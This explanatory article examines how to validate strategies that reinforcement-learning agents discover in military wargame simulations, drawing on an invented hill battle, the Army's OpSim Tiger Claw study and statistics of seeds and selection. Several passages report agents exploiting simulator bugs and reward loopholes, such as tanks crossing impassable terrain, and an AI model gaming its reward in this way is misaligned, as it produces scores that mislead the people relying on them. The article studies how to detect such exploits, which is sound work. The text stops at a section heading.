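# Validating strategies discovered by reinforcement learning agents in military simulations

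## How a learning agent finds strategies in a military simulation

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts towards actions that raise the score. Military researchers use it to train programs, called RL agents, that command forces in simulated battles. An agent can fight thousands of battles in a day, and it sometimes wins in ways no planner had considered. Such a win may point to a real weakness in a force or a plan, or it may come from luck, a mistake in the simulator, an opponent that never reacts, or a badly chosen scoring rule.

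### Wargames, simulations and exercises

Wargames are one of several ways armed forces can try out a battle without fighting it. In a wargame, people make decisions for the opposing sides and then face the consequences, around a map or on a computer. *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a US Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, takes this definition from American joint planning doctrine. Wargames show how people decide under pressure, including the subjective and sometimes irrational choices that equations miss. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, say that wargames neither predict nor fully replicate reality. Each game also follows only one path. At a 2023 panel reported by Seapower magazine, the wargame designer Jeremy Sepinsky said that a winner has found one potential way to succeed among an infinite number of choices.

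A constructive simulation is a computer model of combat in which both the forces and the people commanding them are simulated. It can run the same battle thousands of times and count losses, hours and ammunition. Appleget, in *An Introduction to Wargaming and Modeling and Simulation*, similarly says that wargames are used to investigate human decision-making, and computer simulations to investigate the quantitative side. A constructive simulation is limited to what its builders put in. For example, Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a prototype planning aid from the US Army Cyber Institute that trains a simulated squad to attack in a model of a desert training village. The soldiers cannot enter the buildings, take cover in them or call for artillery.

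A live exercise uses real troops and equipment. GAO ranks it as the most realistic of the three methods, but it has no real enemy, and an army can't repeat it ten thousand times.

RL needs ten thousand repetitions, so it is done in constructive simulations. The boundary between these simulations and wargames has begun to blur. Black (2024), in the doctoral dissertation *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, argues that an event can still meet the spirit of a wargame when a capable program makes one side's decisions. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* reports the opposite view from William Marcellino, who worries that the distinction between wargaming and simulation is disappearing.

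### The learning loop

A small invented battle shows how the learning works. Blue has two platoons and must take a hill held by one Red gun. A bare road leads to the hill from the south, and a wood runs up to its western side. By a fixed rule, the gun fires at the first platoon that comes into view and keeps firing until that platoon is destroyed or out of sight.

At each turn the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers giving the position and losses of both platoons and the gun's target. It then chooses an action for each platoon: advance by the road, advance through the wood, or halt. The simulator computes the result and returns a reward, a number the agent is trained to maximise. Blue gains 10 points for reaching the hill, loses 4 for each platoon destroyed and loses 0.1 for every turn that passes. An episode is one battle, which ends when Blue takes the hill, when both platoons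 are destroyed, or after 20 turns.

The policy is the learned rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025), a paper on agents for combat simulations, defines it as a map from each state of the battle to a probability for each possible action. In the invented example, the policy starts training by giving every action a probability of one third, so the platoons wander at random. Over many episodes, they happen to try most of what two platoons can do.

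| What the platoons happen to do | What follows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both wander and never reach the hill | Time runs out after 20 turns | −2.0 |
| Both advance up the road | The gun destroys both by turn 8 | −8.8 |
| Both go through the wood | The gun destroys the first to emerge; the second takes the hill on turn 14 | +4.6 |
| One halts on the road at long range, the other goes through the wood | The gun keeps firing at the distant platoon and misses; the other takes the hill on turn 12 | +8.8 |

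Most of these points arrive long after the actions that earned them. RL methods therefore credit an action with all the rewards that follow it, usually as a discounted sum: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number a little below 1. Corbett sets γ at 0.99, which makes a point 100 steps away worth about 0.37 of a point now. The invented battle is short enough that γ can be left at 1.

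The training program then updates the policy. In the simplest methods, it raises the probability of the actions taken in any episode that scored above the recent average and lowers it for episodes below the average. Suppose the average so far is −3.0 and one random episode is the fourth in the table, which scores 8.8, or 11.8 above the average. The policy has a preference θ for each action, and each action's probability p is proportional to e^θ. The update adds α × 11.8 × (1 − p) to the preference for the action taken and subtracts α × 11.8 × p from each of the others, where α is a small step size. With α at 0.01, this one episode raises the probability of halting in view of the gun from 33.3 to 36.0 per cent.

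The update changes the policy only slightly, but the new policy produces the same pattern a little more often, and each success strengthens it again. After thousands of episodes, one platoon almost always halts in view of the gun while the other goes round through the wood. An officer would recognise this as fixing the enemy with one element and flanking with the other, although nobody programmed either tactic.

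The simulation uses random numbers to decide whether a long-range shot hits, and a number called the seed determines what they are. Running the same policy with the same seed produces the same battle, but with another seed the distant platoon may be destroyed by turn 3. A training run also has a seed, which determines the random moves from which the policy learns.

Working systems use the same loop on a larger scale. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how the US Army Research Laboratory turned the commercial game *StarCraft II* into a simulation of a brigade attack across a wadi, a desert watercourse. The agent observes 20 small map images and 13 numbers, and chooses a command and a place on the screen for each action. It earns 10 points when Blue, its own side, crosses the wadi and 10 for each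 Red unit destroyed. It loses 10 when Blue retreats back across the wadi or loses a unit.

The learning loop can also settle on a useless strategy. Corbett trained a squad of about ten soldiers to destroy another squad in a simulation running at 50 times normal speed. After 3.8 hours, the average score had levelled off at 7.75, and the squad had killed nobody. Corbett attributes this to the agent settling too early on paths that were only locally the best. The reward scheme may also have contributed. Each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points, and an episode could last 5,000 steps. If the agent made a decision at every step, it could earn up to 10 points by approaching, slightly more than by killing all ten enemy soldiers.

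### Why the search finds both insights and flaws

Such a search finds plans that people miss partly because it can play through a plan more often than any staff can. Goecks and colleagues ran 12,800 battles a day in their version of *StarCraft II*, and 212,000 in 44 hours in OpSim, a military simulator.

The agent also starts without doctrine. Black, a lieutenant colonel in the US Marine Corps, writes that shared training and education can produce a uniformity of thought that limits tactical creativity. He and Darken cite the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would not occur to them. A random search can try such things without anyone listing them first. The agent tries the halt on the open road because it chooses actions at random, including many that a sergeant would forbid.

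The best-documented cases come from board games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, many directly from the researchers involved. In one, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that the Go program AlphaGo Zero, during its 40 days of training, rediscovered the corner openings that human players had refined over centuries. It then dropped some of them for its own openings, which leading players now study. In another, an agent called Diplodocus played England in a version of *Diplomacy* without negotiation. It abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units, but later fought its way back in and finished in a very strong position.

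Dharna and colleagues link such play to how RL weighs risk. Training favours the best average result, whereas people tend to give extra weight to the worst case and keep a margin of safety. A commander who will fight the battle only once has reason to care about that difference. Some plans that look new may therefore be ones experts knew about and thought too dangerous.

The same search also finds mistakes in the simulator. Suppose the program behind the invented battle checks what the gun can see only at the end of each turn. A platoon that dashes across open ground between checks is then invisible to the gun. Sooner or later the agent tries this dash at random, Blue takes the hill on turn 6 without loss, and the episode scores 9.4. That beats the decoy's 8.8, so the updates now favour the dash. The decoy works because a gun can fire at only one target at a time, while the dash exploits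 a shortcut in the code, but the reward does not distinguish between these causes because the agent receives only a series of actions and a high score in both cases.

In early experiments by Goecks and colleagues, the agent drove armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable, because a defect in the simulator let them through. They add that such exploits often go unnoticed during training and are found only when someone examines the trained behaviour closely. Dharna and colleagues treat breakthroughs and exploits as products of the same optimisation process. If that is right, no setting of the algorithm will keep the breakthroughs and discard the exploits, so someone has to separate them afterwards using knowledge the agent lacked.

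The search is also not exhaustive, so a plan may be unsound even if the agent finds no way to beat it. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* notes that RL for combat simulation works in small scenarios but often performs poorly as they grow.

### Scripted opponents and self-play

What the agent discovers depends on the enemy it trains against. The Red gun in the invented battle is a scripted opponent, which follows fixed rules and does not learn. Goecks and colleagues controlled their Red force in two ways. In one, Red carried out the same series of movements in every battle. In the other, they used the game's built-in bot, which runs on hand-written rules, and ordered it to attack all-out. Scripts need few resources, behave predictably, and make it easy to measure whether the agent is improving. But Black notes that they do not adapt, perform badly in situations their programmers did not foresee,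 and are hard to extend to complex scenarios. Training against one script also pushes the policy towards whatever beats that script, such as the decoy, which works so well because the gun never changes target.

In self-play, the agent trains against copies of itself or another learning agent, so its opponent improves too. If the Red gun also learns, it keeps losing the hill while it fires at the distant platoon, until a random switch to the nearer one prevents a loss. Training then makes that switch more common, the decoy stops working, and Blue has to find another tactic. Silver describes self-play as millions of small discoveries, each of which has to work against the current opponent before training builds on it. A tactic that survives this process has passed a harder test than one that beat a scripted opponent. But both sides still learn in the same simulator, so either can exploit an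 error in its rules.

### The policy and the strategy

Training produces a policy, in practice a neural network, which is a large set of numbers that converts each observation into action probabilities. Planners cannot read these numbers, and *Stop Saying "AI" (2026)*, on the military uses of AI, warns that systems built on deep RL, which uses such networks, may be fundamentally opaque to humans. A strategy is the plan that people can recognise in the policy's behaviour, such as a route, a sequence or a choice of targets. For example, a person can write "Hold the gun's attention from the road and take the hill through the wood" in an order and give it to troops who have never seen the network.

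A policy and the strategy people extract from it can differ greatly in quality. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent trained by self-play for *Generals.io*, an online game of armies on a grid. The agent sidesteps approaching armies in ways that even the top players do not, and it sets up small islands of territory behind enemy lines for surprise attacks. It also sometimes gets stuck in one mode, and in one recorded game it went on capturing castles while an enemy attacked it. The attack from behind enemy lines may still be a good idea, even though the agent is unfit for command. A policy may also win reliably through precise timing that no written plan captures, so that the strategy people extract from it fails when they try it.

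For a planner looking for weaknesses, then, the strategy is usually what needs testing. The invented Blue agent has found a winning strategy that an officer can explain in a sentence. Black regards winning as only the first step in showing that an agent can give planners and commanders useful insight. More has to be true before anyone can draw conclusions from the decoy on the road about a real gun and its crew on a real hill.

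## The argument from a simulated win to a real weakness

In the battle for the hill, Blue's agent learned to draw the Red gun's fire from the road while another platoon went round through the wood. An officer might conclude that Red's position has a weakness. Park, Logie and colleagues (2022) make the same inference in general terms in *Peering Through the Fog of War*, where they write that behaviours produced by RL expose unexpected strengths and weaknesses in military operations. They work at the US Army Research Laboratory and at the company that makes the simulator OpSim, and they trained an agent to command a brigade attack. Their experiment is useful for examining what the inference requires.

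### Structural weaknesses and simulator artefacts

A structural weakness is a feature of a real force or plan that a capable opponent could exploit under a range of plausible conditions and that the defender cannot remove with an easy change of behaviour. How easy a change is depends on when the defender discovers the weakness. A planner can move an artillery battery on a map in a minute, but moving it after the crews have dug in may take all night.

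A simulator artefact is an advantage that exists only because the simulator misrepresents or omits something. The dash across open ground is an example, because the advantage would disappear if the program checked continuously whether the gun could see the platoon. Every simulator leaves things out, and most omissions do no harm to a given result. An omission produces an artefact when correcting it would remove the advantage.

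Many wins neither depend on a mistake in the simulator nor reveal a structural weakness. The decoy platoon may have survived because the gun happened to miss in the few battles an analyst watched. Or the decoy may succeed only because the simulated crew never departs from its orders, even though the simulator represents the gun, the ground and those orders correctly. The score can also mislead, because Blue gets full credit for reaching the hill even if the surviving platoon would lose it to a counter-attack ten minutes later.

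A result can also combine a real weakness with a modelling error. Suppose the real gun shoots better at long range than the simulated one. It destroys the decoy platoon on turn 11, too late to stop the other platoon from taking the hill on turn 12. Blue still wins, but losing a platoon cuts its score from 8.8 to 4.8. Sending both platoons through the wood scores 4.6 with either gun, so the decoy's advantage over that simpler plan shrinks from 4.2 points to 0.2.

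The general relation is

A(sim) = A(world) + e(new) − e(old).

Here A is the average advantage of a new strategy over an old one. Each e is the model error for one strategy, its average result in the simulator minus the average result it would have in the world. In the example, A(world) is 0.2, e(new) is 4.0 and e(old) is zero. If A(world) is zero or negative, the errors supply the whole simulated advantage and the win is an artefact. If A(world) is positive but much smaller than A(sim), the weakness is real and the simulator exaggerates it. Errors that help both strategies equally cancel out, so a crude simulator can sometimes rank two strategies correctly while getting both scores wrong.

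RL researchers have a version of this problem. In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue that researchers start out using a simulator as a stand-in for the settings where a program will eventually work, but can end up caring only about high scores in the simulator. An agent is trained only to maximize its score, so the planner has to distinguish strategies that score well in the simulator from those that would work outside it.

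### Weak plans and weak forces

Red's commander can defeat the decoy with a single order to the gun crew to switch targets. Red's vulnerability to the decoy is a weakness of its plan, because the same force can remove it by adopting another plan.

A force has a real weakness if no plan it could carry out would remove that weakness. Suppose Red is defending a hill with one gun, which can fire at only one target at a time. Whatever orders the crew receives, Blue can send two platoons through a wood, lose one and take the hill with the other. To prevent this, Red needs a second gun or some other capability it lacks.

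The claim that Red's current plan is weak needs different evidence from the claim that Red's force is weak. The plan is weak if Blue has some strategy that beats it. The force is weak if, for every plan Red could carry out, Blue has some strategy that beats that plan. An agent that trains against only one Red plan can provide evidence only that this plan is weak, however many battles it fights.

A weakness in a plan can still be structural if the defender cannot easily change the plan. For example, a brigade may have to cross at the only bridge in its sector because it has no time to build another. But most plans are easier to change than most forces. A staff can rewrite an order overnight, whereas a decision to buy more guns may take years to have any effect, so confusing a weakness in the plan with one in the force can be expensive.

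### The five premises

The argument from a simulated win to a structural weakness has five premises:

1. The advantage is real inside the simulator: over many battles, the strategy does better on average than the alternatives.
2. The advantage does not rest on an error or omission in the simulator.
3. The advantage holds across plausible assumptions about matters such as numbers, weapons and weather, and in other models.
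4. The advantage holds against an opponent who adapts.
5. The score matches the commander's aims, and real forces could carry the plan out.

Therefore the real force or plan has the weakness.

The premises follow from the definition of a structural weakness. Premise 1 establishes that there is an advantage to explain, and premise 2 connects that advantage to the real world. Premise 3 is needed because the definition requires a weakness to hold across a range of plausible conditions, and premise 4 because the definition excludes anything the defender can easily remove. Premise 5 is needed because a capable opponent must be able to execute the strategy and must want what it achieves.

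When a premise fails, the simulated win is no longer evidence for the weakness, but the weakness may still exist. For example, an analyst who discards the dash as a bug has learned nothing about how well Red defends the hill, and the route through the wood is still open.

Moderate doubts about each premise can make the whole argument more likely to fail than to hold. Suppose an analyst thinks premise 1 is 80 per cent likely to be true, and gives each later premise the same probability if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

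Strong evidence for one premise also does not make up for a gap in another. Suppose the Red gun learns too, in the same simulator, which checks the gun's view only once a turn. The gun cannot learn to shoot at a platoon it never sees, so the dash keeps working even against an opponent that adapts, although it is still an artefact of the simulator.

### What a failed premise leaves behind

The first premise is the only one whose failure leaves the planner with almost nothing of value. If the strategy won by luck, it is an untested idea, and a staff can produce many of those without large-scale computing.

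If the advantage comes from an error in the simulator, the agent has found a bug that might have misled other users. Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug* proposes that companies building autonomous systems train RL agents to find such failures in the simulators they already own, a practice it calls adversarial verification.

When an advantage depends on a particular assumption, planners can see what they need to find out. If a flanking route works only on dry ground, the commander needs a weather forecast and a patrol to check the soil. If the advantage disappears once the enemy adapts, the attacker may still use it once, and the defender knows which order to change. Park and colleagues say one benefit of their experiment is that a Red planner who has seen the agent's strategy can strengthen Red's plan against it.

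A mismatch between the score and the commander's aims can also be informative. Goecks and colleagues warn that trained policies will sacrifice units for a higher final score, which a human commander may refuse to do. A plan that relies on such sacrifices may still show a defender what an enemy willing to accept those losses could do. And if a plan fails because Blue's radios are too slow, the failure gives some idea of what faster radios would be worth.

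In all these cases, analysts must narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. They might change "the hill is weakly defended" to "the hill is weakly defended while the gun crew keeps its present orders".

### The OpSim study

The attack that Park and colleagues simulated comes from Operation Tiger Claw, a fictional scenario from the Captain's Career Course at Fort Benning, Georgia. Military experts wrote the scenario, including probable plans for both sides (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021, *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*). A Blue cavalry task force has to cross the Thar Thar Wadi, destroy the Red force and seize an area called Objective Lion, so that the rest of its division can pass through to the east. Red has a mechanised infantry battalion with an artillery battery. Each side has 13 entities, such as a tank company or a helicopter platoon.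 Park and colleagues gave Blue the stronger force, following the old rule that an attacker needs roughly three times the defender's strength.

Cole Engineering Services developed OpSim in 2018 to let staffs compare plans quickly. It connects to the Army's command software, where officers draw up friendly and enemy plans. OpSim then plays the plans against each other with different random seeds. Tiger Claw represents a five-hour operation, and OpSim can run it 270 times in just under three seconds.

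The agent commanded all of Blue's entities, choosing from 14 actions that covered movement and firing. Its observation contained 481 numbers, 37 for each Blue entity, including the condition and position of Blue's units. Its only information about Red was a count of the enemy equipment that Blue's sensors detected in each of ten categories. Park and colleagues blocked some illegal actions, such as firing before a unit had acquired a target.

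The reward function gave Blue points for destroying Red equipment and deducted points for Blue's own losses. Units also lost points for being away from their assigned objective, or for moving if they had none. Park and colleagues took the objectives from the operation order and included them to speed up learning. They scaled each part of the reward to between −2 and 2.

Red followed a plan written by people and did not learn. The software allowed both sides to learn, and the team had tried this, but each side's policy kept changing in response to the other, which made the results hard to analyse. They therefore began with only one side learning.

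The agent began training with random behaviour. Imitating a human expert first would have been faster, but Park and colleagues thought it would bias the agent towards human solutions. They ran 100 copies of the simulation in parallel for two weeks and collected about a million battles. Videos of the policy at four points in training show how the plan developed.

| Battles fought | What Blue's units did |
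|---|---|
| 0 | Moved at random from their starting area |
| 30,000 | Attacked with Apache helicopters; ground units did not reach their objectives |
| 420,000 | Sent a tank company towards Red's headquarters, with artillery fire in support |
| 950,000 | Sent a tank company by a northern route, avoided detection and attacked Red's artillery; units reached their objectives |

The northern route was the new part of the agent's plan. The helicopters fought heavily at the start while the tanks went north to destroy the Red artillery as early as possible. The human plan attacked by a different route and reached the eastern part of Objective Lion at a different time. Park and colleagues then tested the trained agent in ten battles, and Red lost all its forces. Most of Blue's units finished fully capable, and losses among its scouts and one of its tank units stayed below 20 per cent.

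### Which premises the study tested

The ten battles give some support to the premise that the advantage is real inside the simulator, because they are evidence that the final policy could win repeatedly. But ten runs give only a rough idea of how often it would fail. Park and colleagues themselves describe a requirement that simulators of this kind run at least 30 repetitions of one Blue plan against one Red plan. At the training rate of about 50 battles a minute, another 1,000 would have taken about 20 minutes.

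Park and colleagues compare the route and timing of the agent's plan with those of the human plan, but they give no loss figures for the human plan in the same battles. This omission is a bigger problem than the number of runs. Blue had the stronger force by design, so the human plan might have won too. The study therefore shows that the northern route succeeded in OpSim, but not how much better it was than the human plan.

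Earlier work at the laboratory did include such a comparison. Goecks and colleagues compared an earlier OpSim agent with a commander that followed rules written by military experts, using 100 battles to test the agent. On average, the agent reduced Blue's losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised Red's from 5.4 to 8.4. But that agent had learned a different plan. It fought only with its tank and infantry companies and kept more vulnerable units out of contact, whereas the later agent opened with helicopters and used artillery. Park and colleagues attribute the new strategies to changes in the observations and the reward. Both plans may be good, but the change makes it harder to attribute the northern route to Red's defence alone, because the agent's design also influenced it.

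The route worked because Red did not detect the tanks, so the result depends on how OpSim models Red's sensors and the northern terrain. Park and colleagues report no separate check of either, so it is unclear whether the advantage came from an error in OpSim.

They acknowledge that they varied few assumptions. Equipment and terrain stayed the same throughout training. They note that in a real operation the estimate of enemy strength would be imperfect, weather could change how easily vehicles move, and unreliable communications would affect what a commander knows about friendly units. A useful policy would have to cope with all of this, and they say research on that problem is still under way.

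The laboratory also had a second model of Tiger Claw, in *StarCraft II*, but Park and colleagues do not report trying the northern route there. Success in that model would have been little evidence of a real weakness, because Goecks and colleagues had estimated how much damage each unit could inflict and absorb, and chose values that kept the battle challenging for both sides. That is a sensible way to build a training problem for an agent, but it makes the simulated force a poor guide to the strength of a real one.

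By design, the study did not test the premise about an adaptive opponent. Red could not post a lookout in the north or move its guns after losing the first thousand battles. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2022) say that scripted opposing forces seldom behave fully as expected, and that disruptive outcomes are therefore rare. Park and colleagues said they were already training a Red agent to look for ways to counter Blue's plans. They also said Red could improve its plan after seeing the northern route, which suggests that they did not regard its weakness as permanent. An opponent's reactions also matter to the laboratory's later work on COA-GPT, a planning aid that uses a language model to draft courses of action. *COA-GPT* (2024) again used the *StarCraft II* version of Tiger Claw, with the game's default program controlling the enemy. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army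 data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the laboratory has since taken COA-GPT to an Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California.

The study supports only part of the premise about aims and execution. The reward included objectives from the operation order, so it reflected some of what a commander would want. But Park and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only some military goals, such as self-protection and destroying enemy forces, and left out others, such as maintaining supplies and gathering intelligence. They also call the agent's complete knowledge of every Blue unit a strong assumption. Their training figures imply about 300 steps per battle, or one for each minute of a five-hour operation. If the agent issued orders at every step, a real headquarters would have to direct 13 units minute by minute to do the same.

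Even if all five premises held, the weakness would belong to a fictional Red force following one plan. Park and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and the northern route as an alternative for a commander to consider. Their evidence is adequate for those two claims, and they do not claim to have found a weakness in a real army.

### The flaws the agents found in the simulator

The same research programme also produced a finding that did not depend on Tiger Claw resembling a real battle. Park, Vindiola and colleagues (2022) write in *Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control* that RL played an "unexpected but significant role" in strengthening the simulation engine by discovering and exploiting weaknesses in its design. They suggest using RL to test and improve other Defense Department systems during development. *Peering Through the Fog of War* likewise recommends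 RL as a stress test for simulation models and lists the discovery of "unexpected behaviors in the simulator" among its results. Neither statement identifies the flaws.

The related papers describe one concrete simulator fault, in which armoured vehicles crossed impassable terrain during early experiments by Goecks and colleagues. The description is brief, and none of the papers specifies whether the fault occurred in OpSim or *StarCraft II*. The report by Narayanan and colleagues covers the first year of work in both simulators and describes no such flaw. There is no public account of what the team repaired.

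That fault matters for Tiger Claw because the battle depends on where vehicles can cross the wadi. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), a later study using the *StarCraft II* version, reports only two viable crossing points. A defender with limited forces would naturally guard those two. If a fault let tanks cross somewhere else, the agent could approach from a direction Red had no reason to guard, and this would look like a clever flanking move on video.

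Nothing in the published work suggests that the northern route relied on such a fault. Goecks and colleagues reported the fault they had found in 2021, before the study that found the route, and the team may have repaired it by then. Someone with access to OpSim could check by comparing the tanks' recorded path with a map of the real ground. If the path crossed a place where no tank could go, the next step would be to repair the simulator, retrain the agent and see whether it still went north.

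## Luck and selection among many simulated battles

The first of the five premises is that a strategy's advantage is real inside the simulator. Analysts can test this premise by running the simulator again, without knowing anything about real terrain or weapons. A strategy can fail this test because it was lucky in a few battles, or because someone picked it from many candidates for a score that was high by chance.

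### Randomness between battles and between training runs

To find out how often a trained policy wins the battle for the hill, an analyst freezes the policy and runs it with many battle seeds.

The training seed determines which policy the analyst tests. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the causes of this variation to nature and nurture. Agents trained by the same algorithm start with different random networks and then learn from different experience. In one training run, the agent may discover the decoy early and refine it, while in another it may settle for sending both platoons through the wood. Ten thousand more battles with the finished policy will not show how another training run would have turned out.

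Which repeats an analyst needs depends on the claim. "This policy beats Red's plan" requires more battles. "RL finds better plans than the staff does" requires more training runs. If an analyst averages the win rates from m training runs, with n battles for each trained policy, the variance of that average is

τ²/m + σ²/(mn),

where τ is the standard deviation of the policies' true win rates and σ is the standard deviation of a single battle's result. Suppose τ is 10 percentage points and σ is 50, as it is for a battle with even odds. One training run tested in 10,000 battles then leaves a standard error of 10 points. Ten training runs tested in 100 battles each leave 3.5 points, with a tenth of the test battles.

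A strategy that only one training run in five discovers may still be sound, since an enemy needs to think of it only once. The variation between runs matters more when a defender searches for weaknesses and finds none. If each run has a 20 per cent chance of finding a given weakness, a single run will miss it 80 per cent of the time, and ten runs will all miss it 11 per cent of the time.

Training runs can differ a great deal. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, trained each of its standard methods 20 times on eight tasks. With two runs, the margin of error on the average score was about 90 per cent of the score. It fell to 40 per cent with three runs and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower margin than all 20, because the first few happened to agree. On the hardest tasks, the margin was still about 30 per cent after 20 runs, because the agent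 occasionally learned nothing useful.

### How much ten wins prove

A policy that wins all ten of its test battles, as the OpSim agent apparently did, could still have a true win rate well below 100 per cent. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 per cent interval excludes only the win rates that would make the observed result very unlikely. When a policy wins all n battles, the lower end of the interval is the rate p at which pⁿ = 0.025. For ten wins, p is 0.69, and a policy with that win rate would win ten in a row about once in 40 attempts.

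| Battles fought, all won | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 69% |
| 30 | 88% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% |

Premise 1 also requires the new strategy to do better than the alternatives. If the staff's existing plan wins 80 per cent of its battles, it will also win ten in a row 11 per cent of the time, so ten wins are weak evidence that the new plan is an improvement.

A standard formula gives the number of repeats needed for each of two options:

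n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ².

Here Δ is the true difference an analyst wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation of one result. The constants give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. With σ at 0.5, detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 1,570 battles per plan. At the speed Park and colleagues trained their agent, a computer could fight the battles for both plans in about an hour.

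The same formula applies to training runs, which cost far more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL "post-training", the stage that refines an already trained model, reports a standard deviation of about 0.05, or five points, between runs. At that spread, confirming a gain of five points takes 16 runs per option, a gain of three points takes 44 and a gain of two points takes about 99. Few laboratories can repeat a two-week training run 99 times. Results in military simulations may vary more or less between runs, so a team has to measure its own spread before using the formula.

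### Choosing the best of many plans

The exact interval assumes that the analyst chose the plan before seeing its results. Suppose a staff tries 200 plans in 30 battles each, and every plan has an even chance of winning each battle. A typical plan wins 15 battles, but the best of the 200 will usually win 22 or 23, or about 75 per cent. For a plan with 23 wins, the exact interval runs from 58 to 90 per cent, which excludes 50 per cent, even though there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of the 200 plans wins 23 or more.

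Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if every estimate is right on average, someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. Ben-Haim gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the truly best plan's estimate. On average, the truly best plan's estimate equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen plan's true value. So the chosen plan's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its own true value, and it is higher whenever luck can affect the choice.

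The effect grows with the number of options. For options of equal true value with independent, normally distributed errors, Smith and Winkler calculate an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. With 200 options, it is about 2.75. A win rate measured over 30 battles at even odds has a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points, so the highest measured win rate among 200 such plans exceeds that plan's true rate by about 25 points on average (2.75 × 9.1).

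Real differences between the options weaken the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, their paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they traced that figure to an error in their simulation and replaced it with 0.54. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If all 200 plans use the same 30 seeds, luck that helps one plan will tend to help the others, so it has less influence on which plan comes out best.

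Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge. Suppose experience suggests that the true win rates of such plans vary around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance of the true rates is then 25 and that of the noise is 83, so only 25/108 of the best plan's lead over the 50 per cent average should count as real. Its estimate falls from 75 to about 56 per cent. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior probabilities. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) and *Valuing Winners* (2026) develop other statistical corrections for an option chosen because it scored best, which are useful when new data are hard to obtain.

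The simplest remedy is to run the chosen plan again with fresh seeds, since new data are easy to generate in a simulator. In 1,000 new battles, the best of the 200 plans will win about 500, with a margin of error of three percentage points.

Fresh seeds work only if nobody has used them to make a choice. A team can reserve a block of seed numbers before training starts and use it once, on the plan it has already chosen. If the team tests 20 plans on the reserved seeds and reports the best score, that score will again tend to be inflated by luck.

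In RL projects, people do much of this selecting themselves. They may train several agents and present the best one, or save copies of the policy during training and keep the highest-scoring one. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) shows that the choice of copy can matter. For one common type of agent, the standard deviation of scores across the last 20 saved copies from a training run was typically between 5 and 21 points, depending on the version and the task. The paper's main results average each run's last few copies, which removes the temptation to pick a good one.

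### How RL researchers report results now

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two of the embarrassing findings that led to current reporting standards. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithms with identical settings but different random seeds, and obtained learning curves that did not overlap. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that in comparisons based on five runs per game on a set of Atari video games, a change that did nothing looked like an improvement more than half the time. By then, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer had published *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a tutorial on choosing the number of runs.

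Many researchers now report a bootstrap interval, which they compute by drawing thousands of new samples, with replacement, from their existing results and measuring how much the average changes. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) tested whether these intervals are reliable. They ran each pairing of eight algorithms and 14 standard tasks about 334,000 times and treated those results as the truth. They then drew small samples and counted how often the intervals missed the true value. When they weighted all tasks equally, the 95 per cent intervals missed too often until each pairing had about 100 runs, whereas highly cited papers had used one, three or five.

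The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed "an anecdote" and recommends intervals based on several training runs, with a correction when researchers compare many methods. *Temporal-Causal Inference*, an example of good current practice, uses 50 training runs per method and starts run number i of every method from the same random state to allow paired comparisons. Even when all 50 runs of a method succeed, it reports an interval of 92.9 to 100 per cent for the chance that a new run would succeed.

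Some statistical conventions suit researchers better than commanders. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging. This makes comparisons between algorithms steadier, but the worst quarter may contain the battles in which Blue loses its whole force. Jordan and colleagues prefer the ordinary mean for anyone who cares about reliability. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes the standard deviation, which describes how much individual runs differ, from the confidence interval, which describes how well researchers know the average. Simulating more battles narrows the interval but leaves the standard deviation about the same, so a commander who fights once still faces just as much variation in the outcome.

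Researchers can also hold back whole scenarios from training. An agent trained from one starting position may learn a sequence of moves that works only from there. Testing it in scenarios with new positions, force sizes or weather shows whether it has learned something more general. Patterson and colleagues note that the separation of training data from test data, routine elsewhere in machine learning, is different or missing in RL.

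### Why fresh seeds do not remove model error

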